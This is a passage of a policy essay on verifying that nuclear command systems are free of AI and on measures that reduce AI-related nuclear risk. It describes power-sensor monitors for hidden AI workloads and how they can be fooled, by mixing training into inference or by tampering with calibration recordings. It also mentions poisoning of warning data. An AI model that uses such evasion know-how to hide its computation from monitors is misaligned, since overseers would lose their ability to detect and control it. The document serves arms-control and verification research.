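His last mechanism relies on the faint radio waves that computers give off as they work, known as Van Eck radiation. A sensor would record the system's normal pattern during the first inspection and raise an alert if a new pattern appeared. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a test of nearly the same idea, in which researchers detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. The sensor wouldn't reveal the code itself, but armed forces shield their command posts to keep such emissions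 from foreign spies, and a sensor that can detect unfamiliar code might also detect when a crew is processing a launch order.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

States have accepted inspections that once seemed impossible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the first US-Soviet arms agreements relied on satellites and other remote methods because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. Under later treaties, each side let teams of 30 monitors live beside its missile factories. Inspectors under the New START treaty counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. Similarly, a hash lets an inspector confirm that a program is the approved one without taking the program away.

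Several procedures that Baker describes could work for the computers that handle launch orders. The host would declare every computer, with its location, serial number and software. Inspectors would choose some at random and arrive at short notice, so that the host had little time to hide anything. They would compare each machine with the declaration and put a tamper-evident seal on its cabinet. If the seal was unbroken on the next visit, they would not have to repeat most of the work. If they received a tip about an undeclared site, they could ask to see it.

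According to Baker, even a false declaration is useful, because a detailed lie is easier to catch than a vague one. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. A supplier's invoice for labelled training images could similarly expose a state that had falsely declared its warning software free of learned models.

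The worst inspection failures involved undeclared sites. Before the 1990s the IAEA checked mainly declared facilities, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. It came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that the early inspection system missed. A state could likewise show inspectors an AI-free warning centre and take its real warnings from another one. The second centre would be much easier to hide than a uranium plant, since it needs little more than a room, some computers and a data link.

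Timing inspections is also harder for AI. The IAEA sets the interval between inspections at one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that it can discover a theft before the thief could finish a weapon. A technician can load a small model onto a computer in minutes, which is too fast for any inspection schedule. Longer-lasting reassurance has to come from things that take time to change, such as cabling, old hardware and the number of trained staff.

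Inspections might also stop in a crisis, when a rival would most want to know whether the other side's warning depended on AI. The 1991 START I treaty let either side suspend nearly the whole inspection system while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis, because neither wanted the other's inspectors to know where its missiles were going. During a similar suspension, a rival would probably have to rely on what its inspectors had seen months earlier.

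Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of checking compliance with AI treaties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. But he limits this conclusion to rules on training models with thousands of specialised chips. His lessons about procedure apply to nuclear command much better than his optimistic conclusion about these difficulties.

Fujimoto and Benz stress that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can show that an AI model will behave safely, and methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are not mature enough to convince every expert. This is a serious problem for a treaty about safe AI, but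 a smaller one for checking an AI-free claim, because inspectors only need to establish whether a model is there.

The comparison with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is more worrying. The convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, because the work involves both governments and companies, research skills have spread around the world, and nearly all the technology has peaceful uses. All of these reasons apply to software, which is also easier to copy than microbes.

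For military AI, Fujimoto and Benz propose that states agree which model weights, code, training data and logs outsiders may inspect, using methods that protect the rest. They also want tamper-resistant monitoring of the computing power that armed forces devote to AI. They suspect that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military AI than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis to test. Neither proposal exists as a working system. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without an inspection agreement that they could extend to software.

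### Experiments since 2025

Most of the recent technical work concerns civilian data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check how a state uses AI chips: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that any one of these could eventually verify compliance alone, but nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. It cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, which add destructive hardware tests and monitoring for active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

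Researchers have made the most progress with power sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200, an AI chip, and recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of current readings, their software could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The inspector owns the probe, so the operator can't simply falsify its readings. But when the researchers disguised training by mixing small updates into ordinary inference, the detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model. Adding a rule aimed at that disguise improved detection. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) also reports that an external meter can detect training hidden among declared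 inference, and that an operator can weaken the detector by varying the amount of real work in each step.

Kimpson (2026) came closest to testing Mittelsteadt's radiation sensor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, but measured electric current instead of radio waves. Kimpson's detector was built only from examples of permitted work and flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

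Kimpson then tampered with the 28 minutes of permitted-work recordings that set the alarm threshold by adding 90 seconds of training. This made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely, and its behaviour on permitted work did not reveal the fault. If a state already had AI running when inspectors installed such a sensor, the sensor could be calibrated to treat it as normal. Inspectors therefore have to use some other method at the first inspection to establish that the system is AI-free.

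An inspector can learn much less from total power use than from the pattern of use over time. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements of Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116 percent of the chip's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the operator can do the hidden work in a faster number format, and because the energy needed for each calculation varies. The figure fell to 5.9 percent when the inspector had the most extra access they considered, including the ability to rerun the declared work.

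*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses the secrecy problem with a design for a device, not yet built, that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator kept the original data. The inspector could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data against the rules without showing them to the inspector. Optical splitters would let the operator see everything the inspector received, so neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

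The design would be hard to adapt to nuclear command because it mainly stops an operator from secretly sending results out of a building, whereas the worry about a warning centre is AI output coming in. Governments are also unlikely to hand over their launch messages, even to a secure facility. They might be more willing to use the device on exercise traffic, which would at least show which computers normally send data to the centre.

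These methods improve on what existed in 2021, but they come from cooperative laboratories, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to fool the detector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes a much tougher opponent, a state that may be willing to spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. There is no public record of two nuclear rivals trying any of these methods on a command system.

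### Small models on ordinary computers

Monitoring large-scale computing can't do much to verify an AI-free claim, because the AI may be tiny. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for activities that use thousands of AI chips for months, and deliberately excluded smaller ones. A filter that separates missile plumes from forest fires might have only a million learned numbers. If it uses each number once per image, it needs about two million operations per image, so an ordinary processor that performs ten billion operations a second could run it 5,000 times a second. Its file would be about four megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph.

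The training would not reveal the filter either. Engineers could have trained it months earlier on a single chip, or in a civilian data centre where training models is allowed. A rival that counted every AI chip in the country would still not know whether someone had copied the trained filter onto a warning computer.

Power monitoring has the same weakness. Even in the best case that Kimpson and colleagues calculated, monitoring could not rule out the use of 5.9 percent of a chip's capacity. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second in a common AI number format, so 5.9 percent is about 18 trillion, enough to run the filter about nine million times a second. Much of the experimental success also comes from recognising training, particularly the step that updates the model's numbers. A model installed in a warning centre has finished training and never performs that step.

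Kimpson's method might suit nuclear computers better than data centres. A launch-code checker repeats the same few operations, so unfamiliar work should stand out. But nobody has published a test of the method on a small model hidden in an ordinary processor.

Large language models are easier to rule out. The most capable ones need hundreds of gigabytes of memory and run at a useful speed only on AI chips, so they cannot be running in a room that has no such chips and no outside connection. A hardware inspection could exclude the largest models and still miss the plume filter, which is much closer to what engineers would want to put in a warning chain.

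### What a state could show

A state has a better chance of proving that something exists, such as a switch, a gap between two networks or a trained crew, than of proving that something never happened anywhere.

| Claim | What an inspector could examine | What could still be hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person must close a switch before a launch order leaves | The switch, its wiring and a demonstration | What that person saw beforehand |
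| No data can enter this room from a network that uses AI | Cables, one-way links and radio shielding | Files that someone carries in, or a second room elsewhere |
| A crew can assess an attack without AI | Staff rosters and an exercise with the models switched off | Whether the crew normally relies on AI |
| The code checker runs only the approved program | Readable code, and a hash taken with trusted equipment | Altered chips, or changes after the visit |
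| No upstream report used AI | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

For missile warning, the exercise is probably the most informative of these, and foreign observers could watch it without seeing the real sensors or thresholds. The observers should choose which shift to watch, in case the host has trained one excellent crew for visitors. The exercise would also reveal how good the crew was, and a state with a weak crew might refuse for that reason alone.

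For the code checker, the host could build several identical units with no real codes in them and let inspectors choose one at random to take apart. The host would then seal the others and put them into service. Inspectors could examine the chips as closely as they liked without touching a live system. But if the host had altered one unit in ten, inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of missing it. The method works much better if they can take apart several units.

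The last claim in the table cannot be verified. Inspectors would need months or years of records from every analyst whose work might reach a nuclear planner, and no government will give another state that kind of access to its intelligence agencies. Even full access would not be enough, because retyped chatbot output carries no reliable trace of where it came from.

### Random inspections: an illustration

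Inspectors can rarely examine everything, so they often have to sample. The numbers in this illustration are invented. A state declares 100 systems to be AI-free, but 5 of them contain hidden AI. Inspectors choose 20 at random and examine each one perfectly. They miss the violation only if all 5 of those systems are among the 80 that they leave alone. The chance of this is

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32,

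so they find at least one hidden AI with probability 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, or 68 percent.

In practice the inspectors will not recognise every hidden model. If they recognise one only 30 percent of the time, each hidden AI in the sample has a 70 percent chance of escaping. Let p(k) be the probability that the sample includes exactly k of the 5 systems. The chance of finding at least one is then

1 − [p(0) + p(1) × 0.7 + p(2) × 0.7² + … + p(5) × 0.7⁵]

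The values of p(0), p(1), p(2) and p(3) are about 0.32, 0.42, 0.21 and 0.05. The sum in brackets is about 0.73, so the chance of detection falls to about 27 percent.

Larger samples can't make up for poor recognition. With perfect inspections, the team would need to examine 37 systems to have a 90 percent chance of detection. If it recognised AI in only 30 percent of the systems that contained it, examining all 100 systems would give only an 83 percent chance, because the chance of missing all five that contain AI is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. Better methods for recognising small models would help more than extra inspectors.

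Repeating the inspection helps if the mistakes on each visit are independent. Five yearly visits, each with a 27 percent chance of success, would then have a 79 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But a disguise that fools the inspectors once may well fool them every time, in which case later visits help mostly by checking systems that earlier teams had not sampled.

The chance of detection also depends on the number of violations. If only one system hides AI, a sample of 20 has a 20 percent chance of exposing it when inspectors always recognise AI, and a 6 percent chance when they recognise it 30 percent of the time. Inspectors have better odds at data centres, which produce many records to check. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who falsified one record in a thousand, regardless of the total number of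 records. A nuclear command system has far fewer parts, and even one hidden model could be a serious violation if it were in a critical part.

Inspectors can also accuse a state wrongly. If they mistook 5 percent of AI-free systems for violations, inspecting 20 of them would produce one false accusation on average. An agreement would need a private procedure for resolving suspicious findings before anyone announced them. The IAEA, for example, normally begins by asking the state for an explanation.

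### How much confidence is enough

Lin doubts that high-confidence verification is possible, but an agreement may not need it. Mittelsteadt uses a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who held that verification should detect a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater any benefit. By that standard, verification would need to detect a learned filter that could suppress a warning, but not autocomplete on a nuclear planner's laptop.

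For the most sensitive nuclear material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion from declared sites. The target is high because a state that cheats successfully gains a bomb. A state that hides AI in its nuclear command usually gains less, and it bears much of the risk itself, since a faulty model could block the state's own launch order or start a war the state didn't want.

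For a given penalty, the more a state gains from cheating, the more confident inspectors must be of catching it. In a rough calculation, if a state gains G from cheating, loses L when caught, and expects inspectors to catch it with probability p, cheating stops being worthwhile once p × L is greater than G. If the chance of detection is 68 percent, the penalty has to be about one and a half times the gain, and at 27 percent, nearly four times. A low chance of detection can therefore deter a state that has little to gain, provided getting caught has real consequences. Deterring the government does not address a model that a contractor installed without its knowledge.

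A commitment to keep AI out of the launch decision and its execution comes closest to meeting Nitze's standard. It covers relatively few systems, so inspectors could examine every declared one instead of sampling. The software is short, and a state would gain little from adding AI to it. An undeclared launch channel would remain possible, but a state would have to build it, staff it and practise with it in secret, which would give intelligence agencies chances to detect it. Moderate confidence would be enough, and inspectors could plausibly provide it if both governments accepted the inspections.

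For missile warning, the wording of the commitment matters a great deal. Nobody could confirm that a whole warning network contains no learned model. A promise to maintain a separate human assessment based on AI-free data is more practical, because observers can watch the crew at work and inspect the ground equipment that brings in its data. They would still have to take the satellite's software on trust. This falls well short of the IAEA's 90 percent, but it might be enough for a rival whose main fear is that nobody on the other side can work without AI.

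Foreign inspectors could provide almost no confidence about how a state uses AI in intelligence, even about whether it follows a modest rule that analysts must label and check claims that depend on AI. A country's own inspectors general could audit such a rule, because they already have access to the reports and the people who write them. Between rivals, the rule would have to remain a promise, supported by steps that need no verification.

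## Reducing the risk where claims cannot be checked

A government can make an AI error less likely to end in a nuclear launch even if it has only partly separated AI-enabled functions from AI-free ones and can't prove even that to anyone. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) listed AI shaping "what commanders believe to be true" among the most consequential dangers. A government can look for this influence in its own command system, and it can arrange its forces so that a mistaken belief does less damage.

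### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent examination, repeated every few years, of how an accident, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised person could set off a nuclear weapon. The United States held one in the early 1990s, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney appointed a commission under former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. Most of its work is still secret, but it is known to have led to a change on missile submarines, whose crews could until then physically launch without a code from outside the boat. The Navy put a key that the captain needs for a launch into a safe, and the combination now arrives with the launch order. Congress required a second independent review in the defence act for fiscal 2022, covering the weapons, NC3 and attack warning. Its findings do not appear to be public.

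The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, called in September 2026 for AI-informed reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. It argues that earlier reviewers could assume systems behave largely as designed and engineers can test them adequately, but that AI may invalidate both assumptions. It also notes that few people who build frontier models understand nuclear operations, and few nuclear operators understand advanced AI. A review team would need expertise in both fields.

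Such a team could use an internal auditor's methods, including the inventory, the tracing and the switch-off test, without reporting to the commanders who bought the software. It should also examine the staff. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment says the US programme for vetting people who work with nuclear weapons will have to expand as AI spreads into command systems, partly because conversations with AI have changed some users' behaviour.

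These reviews cannot keep up with changes to the software. If a supplier updates a program every three months and reviewers come every five years, they see one version in twenty. A government can reduce this problem by ordering a smaller review whenever someone adds a learned model or cuts the staff who could do the job without the model.

A secret review also does little to reassure a rival. But if the United States repairs a fault that could have caused a mistaken launch, Russia is safer whether or not it believes the repair was made.

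### A risk assessment for each tool

The Pentagon also needs a way to judge each AI tool before it enters service. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, proposes a standard assessment. STRATCOM, DARPA, the National Nuclear Security Administration (which looks after the warheads) and two Pentagon policy offices would write it. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply it. The memo also proposes adding DARPA and the AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees trade-offs in nuclear modernisation and has no members focused on AI.

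Evaluators would measure how often a model invents things, using data from the task it will do. They would watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack it, for example by poisoning its training data, to see how the model and its operators react. Oversight would be stricter where a failure could cause escalation, so a model that predicts how warheads age would face lighter checks than one that supports missile warning.

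Testing operators together with the model is the most valuable part, because experiments on trust in AI have given such different results. In a tabletop exercise that Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues ran for the US State Department, players trusted human sources of advice more than machine ones (*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, 2023). Crews who use a tool every day may behave differently, and evaluators can find out only by testing them.

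The plan is awkward because STRATCOM would help write the test and then help apply it to tools it has requested. Council seats for DARPA and the AI office would provide some balance, though the Pentagon has struggled to staff its oversight of responsible AI. Outside reviewers could repeat a sample of the assessments as part of a fail-safe review.

Rare failures are a more serious limit on testing. If a crew and its AI get through 300 realistic trials without a serious error, evaluators can be 95 percent confident only that the serious error rate is below about 1 percent. Such trials can justify rejecting a bad tool, but they fall far short of showing that a tool is safe for missile warning.

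The memo takes its list of technical problems from a general AI risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, the report of a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists, warns against assuming that general frameworks will carry over to nuclear systems. The two positions are compatible if the Pentagon uses the general list as a starting point and sets much stricter pass marks.

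The roundtable report also recommends "firebreaks" against function creep, the gradual movement of a tool into more sensitive work. A program might first sort satellite images, then rank sites by importance, and planners might eventually copy its ranking into a target list. The firebreaks would require a new review, new tests and new permission for each such move. Without them, the original assessment would cover less and less of how people use the tool.

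Participants suggested that AI companies could set their own red lines against use in launch authority. Kimball doubts that governments can count on the companies' leaders. The Anthropic dispute gives his view some support, since the Pentagon turned to another supplier when Anthropic insisted on limits.

### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as disclosure or notification, that lowers suspicion without full verification. Wehsener and colleagues, working for the Institute for Security and Technology, saw considerable obstacles to a full arms control regime for AI and looked for smaller steps. They sorted these into four groups and placed each on a scale from low to high effort.

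| Type of measure | A small step | An ambitious step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on use | An official says the country will not build an AI system for automatic retaliation | Nuclear-armed states sign an agreement limiting AI in NC3 |
| Safety and standards | An official commits the country to testing standards for its nuclear systems | Several countries agree on testing standards and inspections |
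| Crisis communication | An ambassador messages a counterpart on WhatsApp about an incident with an AI weapon | The American, Russian and Chinese presidents share a hotline |
| Education and openness | A department briefs its staff on AI | Countries exchange definitions of AI applications and threats |

The small steps are meant to reduce the risk that two states that don't want a nuclear war misread each other. They don't prevent deception, because a state that wanted to deceive its rivals could take every one of them. Participants in the exercise worried that unclear red lines on AI in NC3 could be highly destabilising, and a state can clarify its red lines without proving that it obeys them. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) similarly lists signalling and transparency as a separate path from action on capabilities.

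Exchanging definitions of AI is a good place to start. If an American official mentions "AI in early warning", a Chinese planner needs to know whether that means a fixed-threshold detector from the 1970s or a neural network. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT set a precedent in 2015, when they published a glossary of nuclear terms, with China leading the work. A glossary can prevent misunderstandings without changing anyone's plans, though the 2015 one did nothing to slow China's nuclear build-up. Governments would not need to agree on a common definition, which Russia would probably resist. Each could publish its own and say whether, for example, a statistical tracking filter counts as AI.

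In exchanges of doctrine, states would explain what they intend to do. Officers might explain how they would treat a cyberattack on a conventional intelligence network that also feeds nuclear planning, or whether an alert from an AI tool alone could raise the readiness of their forces. Secrecy limits how much they can reveal, and a rival may suspect that the answers are false. Even so, it is useful to learn in peacetime which questions the other side had not considered.

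### Regular reports on AI use

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts. The reports would cover the AI tools in their nuclear command systems and what they have done to reduce the risks. The group would also discuss further limits. In a September 2026 editorial for the Arms Control Association, he added independent audits to the proposal.

The nearest precedents are the national reports to the 2026 NPT conference, in which the United States and Russia each described their policy on human control in general terms. A more useful report could specify which of the five nuclear command functions use learned models, when crews last practised without the models, and how many serious AI errors the state had recorded that year.

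Military staffs will object that such reports would show an enemy where to attack. That objection is reasonable for software versions and network diagrams, but much weaker for a list of functions. Reports could also be empty or false, but readers would notice an empty one, and intelligence agencies could compare a detailed false one with contracts and leaks. Foreign auditors are unlikely to get access, so national bodies such as the US Government Accountability Office would probably have to do the audits. Their work carries more weight in countries where auditors can criticise the government.

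### A moratorium

A moratorium would stop certain uses of AI for a limited time without settling whether they should ever be allowed. Existing proposals mostly concern particular uses. Hruby and Miller say states should avoid using AI for automated retaliatory launch, and Kimball would keep AI-assisted software out of nuclear target selection. A broader moratorium on AI in nuclear decision-making could also cover attack assessment and the drafting of options, and last until each state had completed a fail-safe review.

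The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observed a moratorium on nuclear tests from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States began another in 1992, which helped prepare the way for a test ban treaty. These cases show that states can stop before they have agreed on a treaty, and that a moratorium can collapse quickly. However, instruments can detect most nuclear explosions from far away, while nothing comparable can detect a new AI model in a command post. To improve the climate for talks, Kimball suggests a freeze on strategic launchers, which satellites can count. He puts the totals at fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia and about 550 for China. Governments could check compliance with this freeze while they negotiated over AI, though it would not let them verify a moratorium on AI.

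A pause would also delay useful tools. Agahi describes how AI could help staff recognise a false alarm by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. This is a good reason to exempt from it tools that run alongside a working AI-free channel, but it does not justify letting AI draft nuclear options, where a mistake is much harder to recognise.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The classic logic is that a leader who has handed retaliation to a machine can't back down, so an enemy may find the threat easier to believe. But the leader also couldn't stop retaliation triggered by a false alarm. States with submarines that can survive a first strike already have a believable threat of retaliation, so automating it would add this danger for little gain.

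Another common objection is that AI changes too quickly for any agreement. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, replies that what matters is how quickly armed forces can absorb AI, which takes years rather than months. This is convincing for the parts of NC3 that engineers must certify, but less so for intelligence work, where the US military was using general-purpose language models in a war within a few years of their invention. A moratorium would therefore be easiest to keep in option drafting, targeting and attack assessment, and close to useless for the intelligence that informs them.

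### Links for a crisis

A leader who receives an alarming report may be able to ask the other side about it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages had taken hours to pass between them during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. That agreement, which has no expiry date, would be a natural template for handling AI incidents. If a faulty AI system led one side to send bomber crews to their planes, its officers could explain the mistake before the other side reacted.

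The roundtable report mentions CATALINK, an Institute for Security and Technology concept for a simple, robust network that leaders of nuclear-armed states could use even if ordinary communications failed. One roundtable panelist argued that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels moves more slowly and with more restraint. Any such link should therefore carry written messages translated by human linguists. Using text also avoids the risk of a faked voice on a telephone line, and using human linguists avoids the risk that a language model softens or sharpens a phrase, which could do a lot of harm.

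A country may install a link and still not answer it. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Cooperation can also fail earlier. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to build a centre in Moscow where their officers would share missile warning data, but it never opened. Regular exercises would help, since officers who talk every month are more likely to answer during a crisis. Even a good link might be too slow for a missile attack, and it is more useful in a crisis that lasts for days.

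### Pledges not to interfere

States could promise not to attack or tamper with the satellites, radars and communications links that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. This would reduce the danger of entanglement and protect the direct sensor feeds that an AI-free warning channel needs.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with the satellites and other remote systems that each used to check the other's compliance. New START, which has since expired, contained a similar rule. These rules concerned verification, so it was debatable how far they protected a satellite built only for warning. A narrower restraint has spread since April 2022, when the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Later that year 155 states voted for a UN resolution calling for the same commitment,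 but Russia and China voted against it.

AI introduces another form of interference, data poisoning, and Wehsener and colleagues propose a norm against poisoning "safety critical data streams". A state that poisons its rival's warning data may prevent the system from detecting a real attack, but it may also cause the rival to see an attack that isn't happening. Both sides have an interest in preventing such a false warning.

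The serious military objection to these pledges is that sparing a warning satellite helps the enemy fight if the satellite also tracks conventional missiles. The enemy might also move more conventional work onto protected satellites. A pledge would be easier to keep if it covered a short list of systems whose main job was nuclear warning or nuclear communications. Everyone would notice a missile hitting a satellite, but the victim of a cyber intrusion might not know whether the intruder was spying, preparing an attack or poisoning data. A pledge also binds only the states that make it, and the attack on Russia's radar at Armavir came from Ukraine.

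### The Firebreaks project

The Arms Control Association is running the most direct attempt to turn these ideas into a single programme, with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, a London think tank. The network's *Firebreaks* calls earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to draft specific policy options, test them for the United States through tabletop exercises and other methods, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the options would work there. The Carnegie Corporation of New York is funding the project.

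As of early December 2026, the project seems to have published mainly descriptions of this plan. Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* repeats the promise of a "comprehensive menu", but the menu does not appear to be public. Kimball credits the project's coordinator with help on his July speech, which uses "firebreaks" to mean automatic barriers that stop a command system from taking any step towards nuclear use without human approval. In November, Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argued that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The direction is sensible, but until the menu and the exercise results are published, there is no way to tell whether the project has solved the problems that defeated more general proposals.

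### Waiting for the attack to be certain

Changes in nuclear posture (how a state deploys its weapons and when it plans to use them) can limit the harm from an AI error that gets past every other safeguard. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. The Nobel Laureates Assembly's 2025 Chicago declaration addressed the same concern with specific proposals for preserving decision time in a nuclear crisis, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*.

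For the United States, the biggest step would be to stop relying on launching silo-based missiles before incoming warheads explode. The president would plan to wait for detonations to confirm an attack before deciding whether to retaliate. In Blair's timeline, it would then become clear at about minute 30 that a warning was false, because no warhead had arrived. The 1979 alarm was found to be false in six to eight minutes, so this plan would have left ample time. Waiting also provides one of the conditions in Lin's six criteria, a clear right answer against which people can check the AI. This approach works even if no one knows which model made the error, or whether a model was involved.

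Britain already keeps its missile submarines at several days' notice to fire. The United States has moved a little in this direction. In 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans, while keeping the ability to do it.

Supporters of prompt launch argue that it strengthens deterrence, because a state that waits invites an enemy to strike first. The United States has about 400 missiles in silos, and an attacker who knew they would stay there could hope to destroy most of them. The opening strike might also kill the president and cut the links to the forces, so that nobody could order retaliation. If AI or better sensors made submarines easier to find, a state that depended on them would be vulnerable. Critics of taking missiles off alert add that putting them back on alert in a crisis could look like preparation for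 an attack.

The submarines are the best answer to the first point. Suppose eight American boats are at sea, each with 20 missiles and four warheads on each missile, which is in line with public estimates. Even if every silo were lost, the country would still have

8 × 20 × 4 = 640 warheads.

It is hard to imagine a goal for which a rational attacker would accept that retaliation. The threat to the president and the communications links is harder to address, because surviving submarines are of little use if they never receive an order. Airborne command posts and a practised line of succession reduce the danger but can't remove it. A state can also base its plans and exercises on waiting before it launches, but keep the technical ability to launch early so that an enemy can't count on it to wait. This preserves some deterrence but also some risk of a mistaken launch.

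On balance, the case for waiting is strong for the United States. Both this case and the case for a slower warning channel are weaker for a state whose leaders or few weapons might not survive a first strike.

Waiting for detonations does not help when the false report is about something slower, such as an enemy moving warheads to its missile units. A leader who believed such a report might use nuclear weapons first. Kimball's other proposal, that states agree the "sole purpose" of their nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, would make this less likely, because a report of preparations would no longer be a reason to strike. The Biden administration considered such a policy and rejected it in 2022 as too risky. American allies partly rely on the possibility that the United States would use nuclear weapons to stop an overwhelming conventional attack. A declaration is also easy to reverse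 and hard for a rival to believe, so its main value would be in changing the plans and training of the state that made it.

Current politics favours neither change. Perry World House notes that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wants "rationally employable, limited options" for nuclear use, and that France plans to enlarge its arsenal. Still, a president can order posture changes without a partner, which is a practical advantage over nearly every other measure here.

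A state can also carry out fail-safe reviews and risk assessments alone. It can begin reports, a moratorium or a non-interference pledge by itself, though these do more good if rivals join. Exchanges and crisis links need at least two governments.

| Measure | Failure it mainly addresses | Can one state adopt it alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fail-safe review | Unnoticed AI influence; lost fallback | Yes |
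| Risk assessment for each tool | Unnoticed AI influence; also lost fallback if crews must work without the tool | Yes |
| Firebreaks against function creep | Unnoticed AI influence | Yes |
| Exchange of definitions and doctrine | Misreading by an adversary | No, but it can publish its own |
| Regular reports on AI use | Misreading by an adversary; unnoticed AI influence at home | Yes, as a first step |
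| Moratorium on AI in nuclear decisions | Unnoticed AI influence; lost fallback | Yes, as a first step |
| Crisis links and incident notices | Misreading by an adversary | No |
| Non-interference pledge | Misreading by an adversary; loss of the sensors a fallback needs | Yes, but it restrains only that state |
| Less reliance on launch before detonations | Too little time | Yes |
| Sole-purpose policy | Too little time in a slow crisis; misreading by an adversary, if it believes the policy | Yes |
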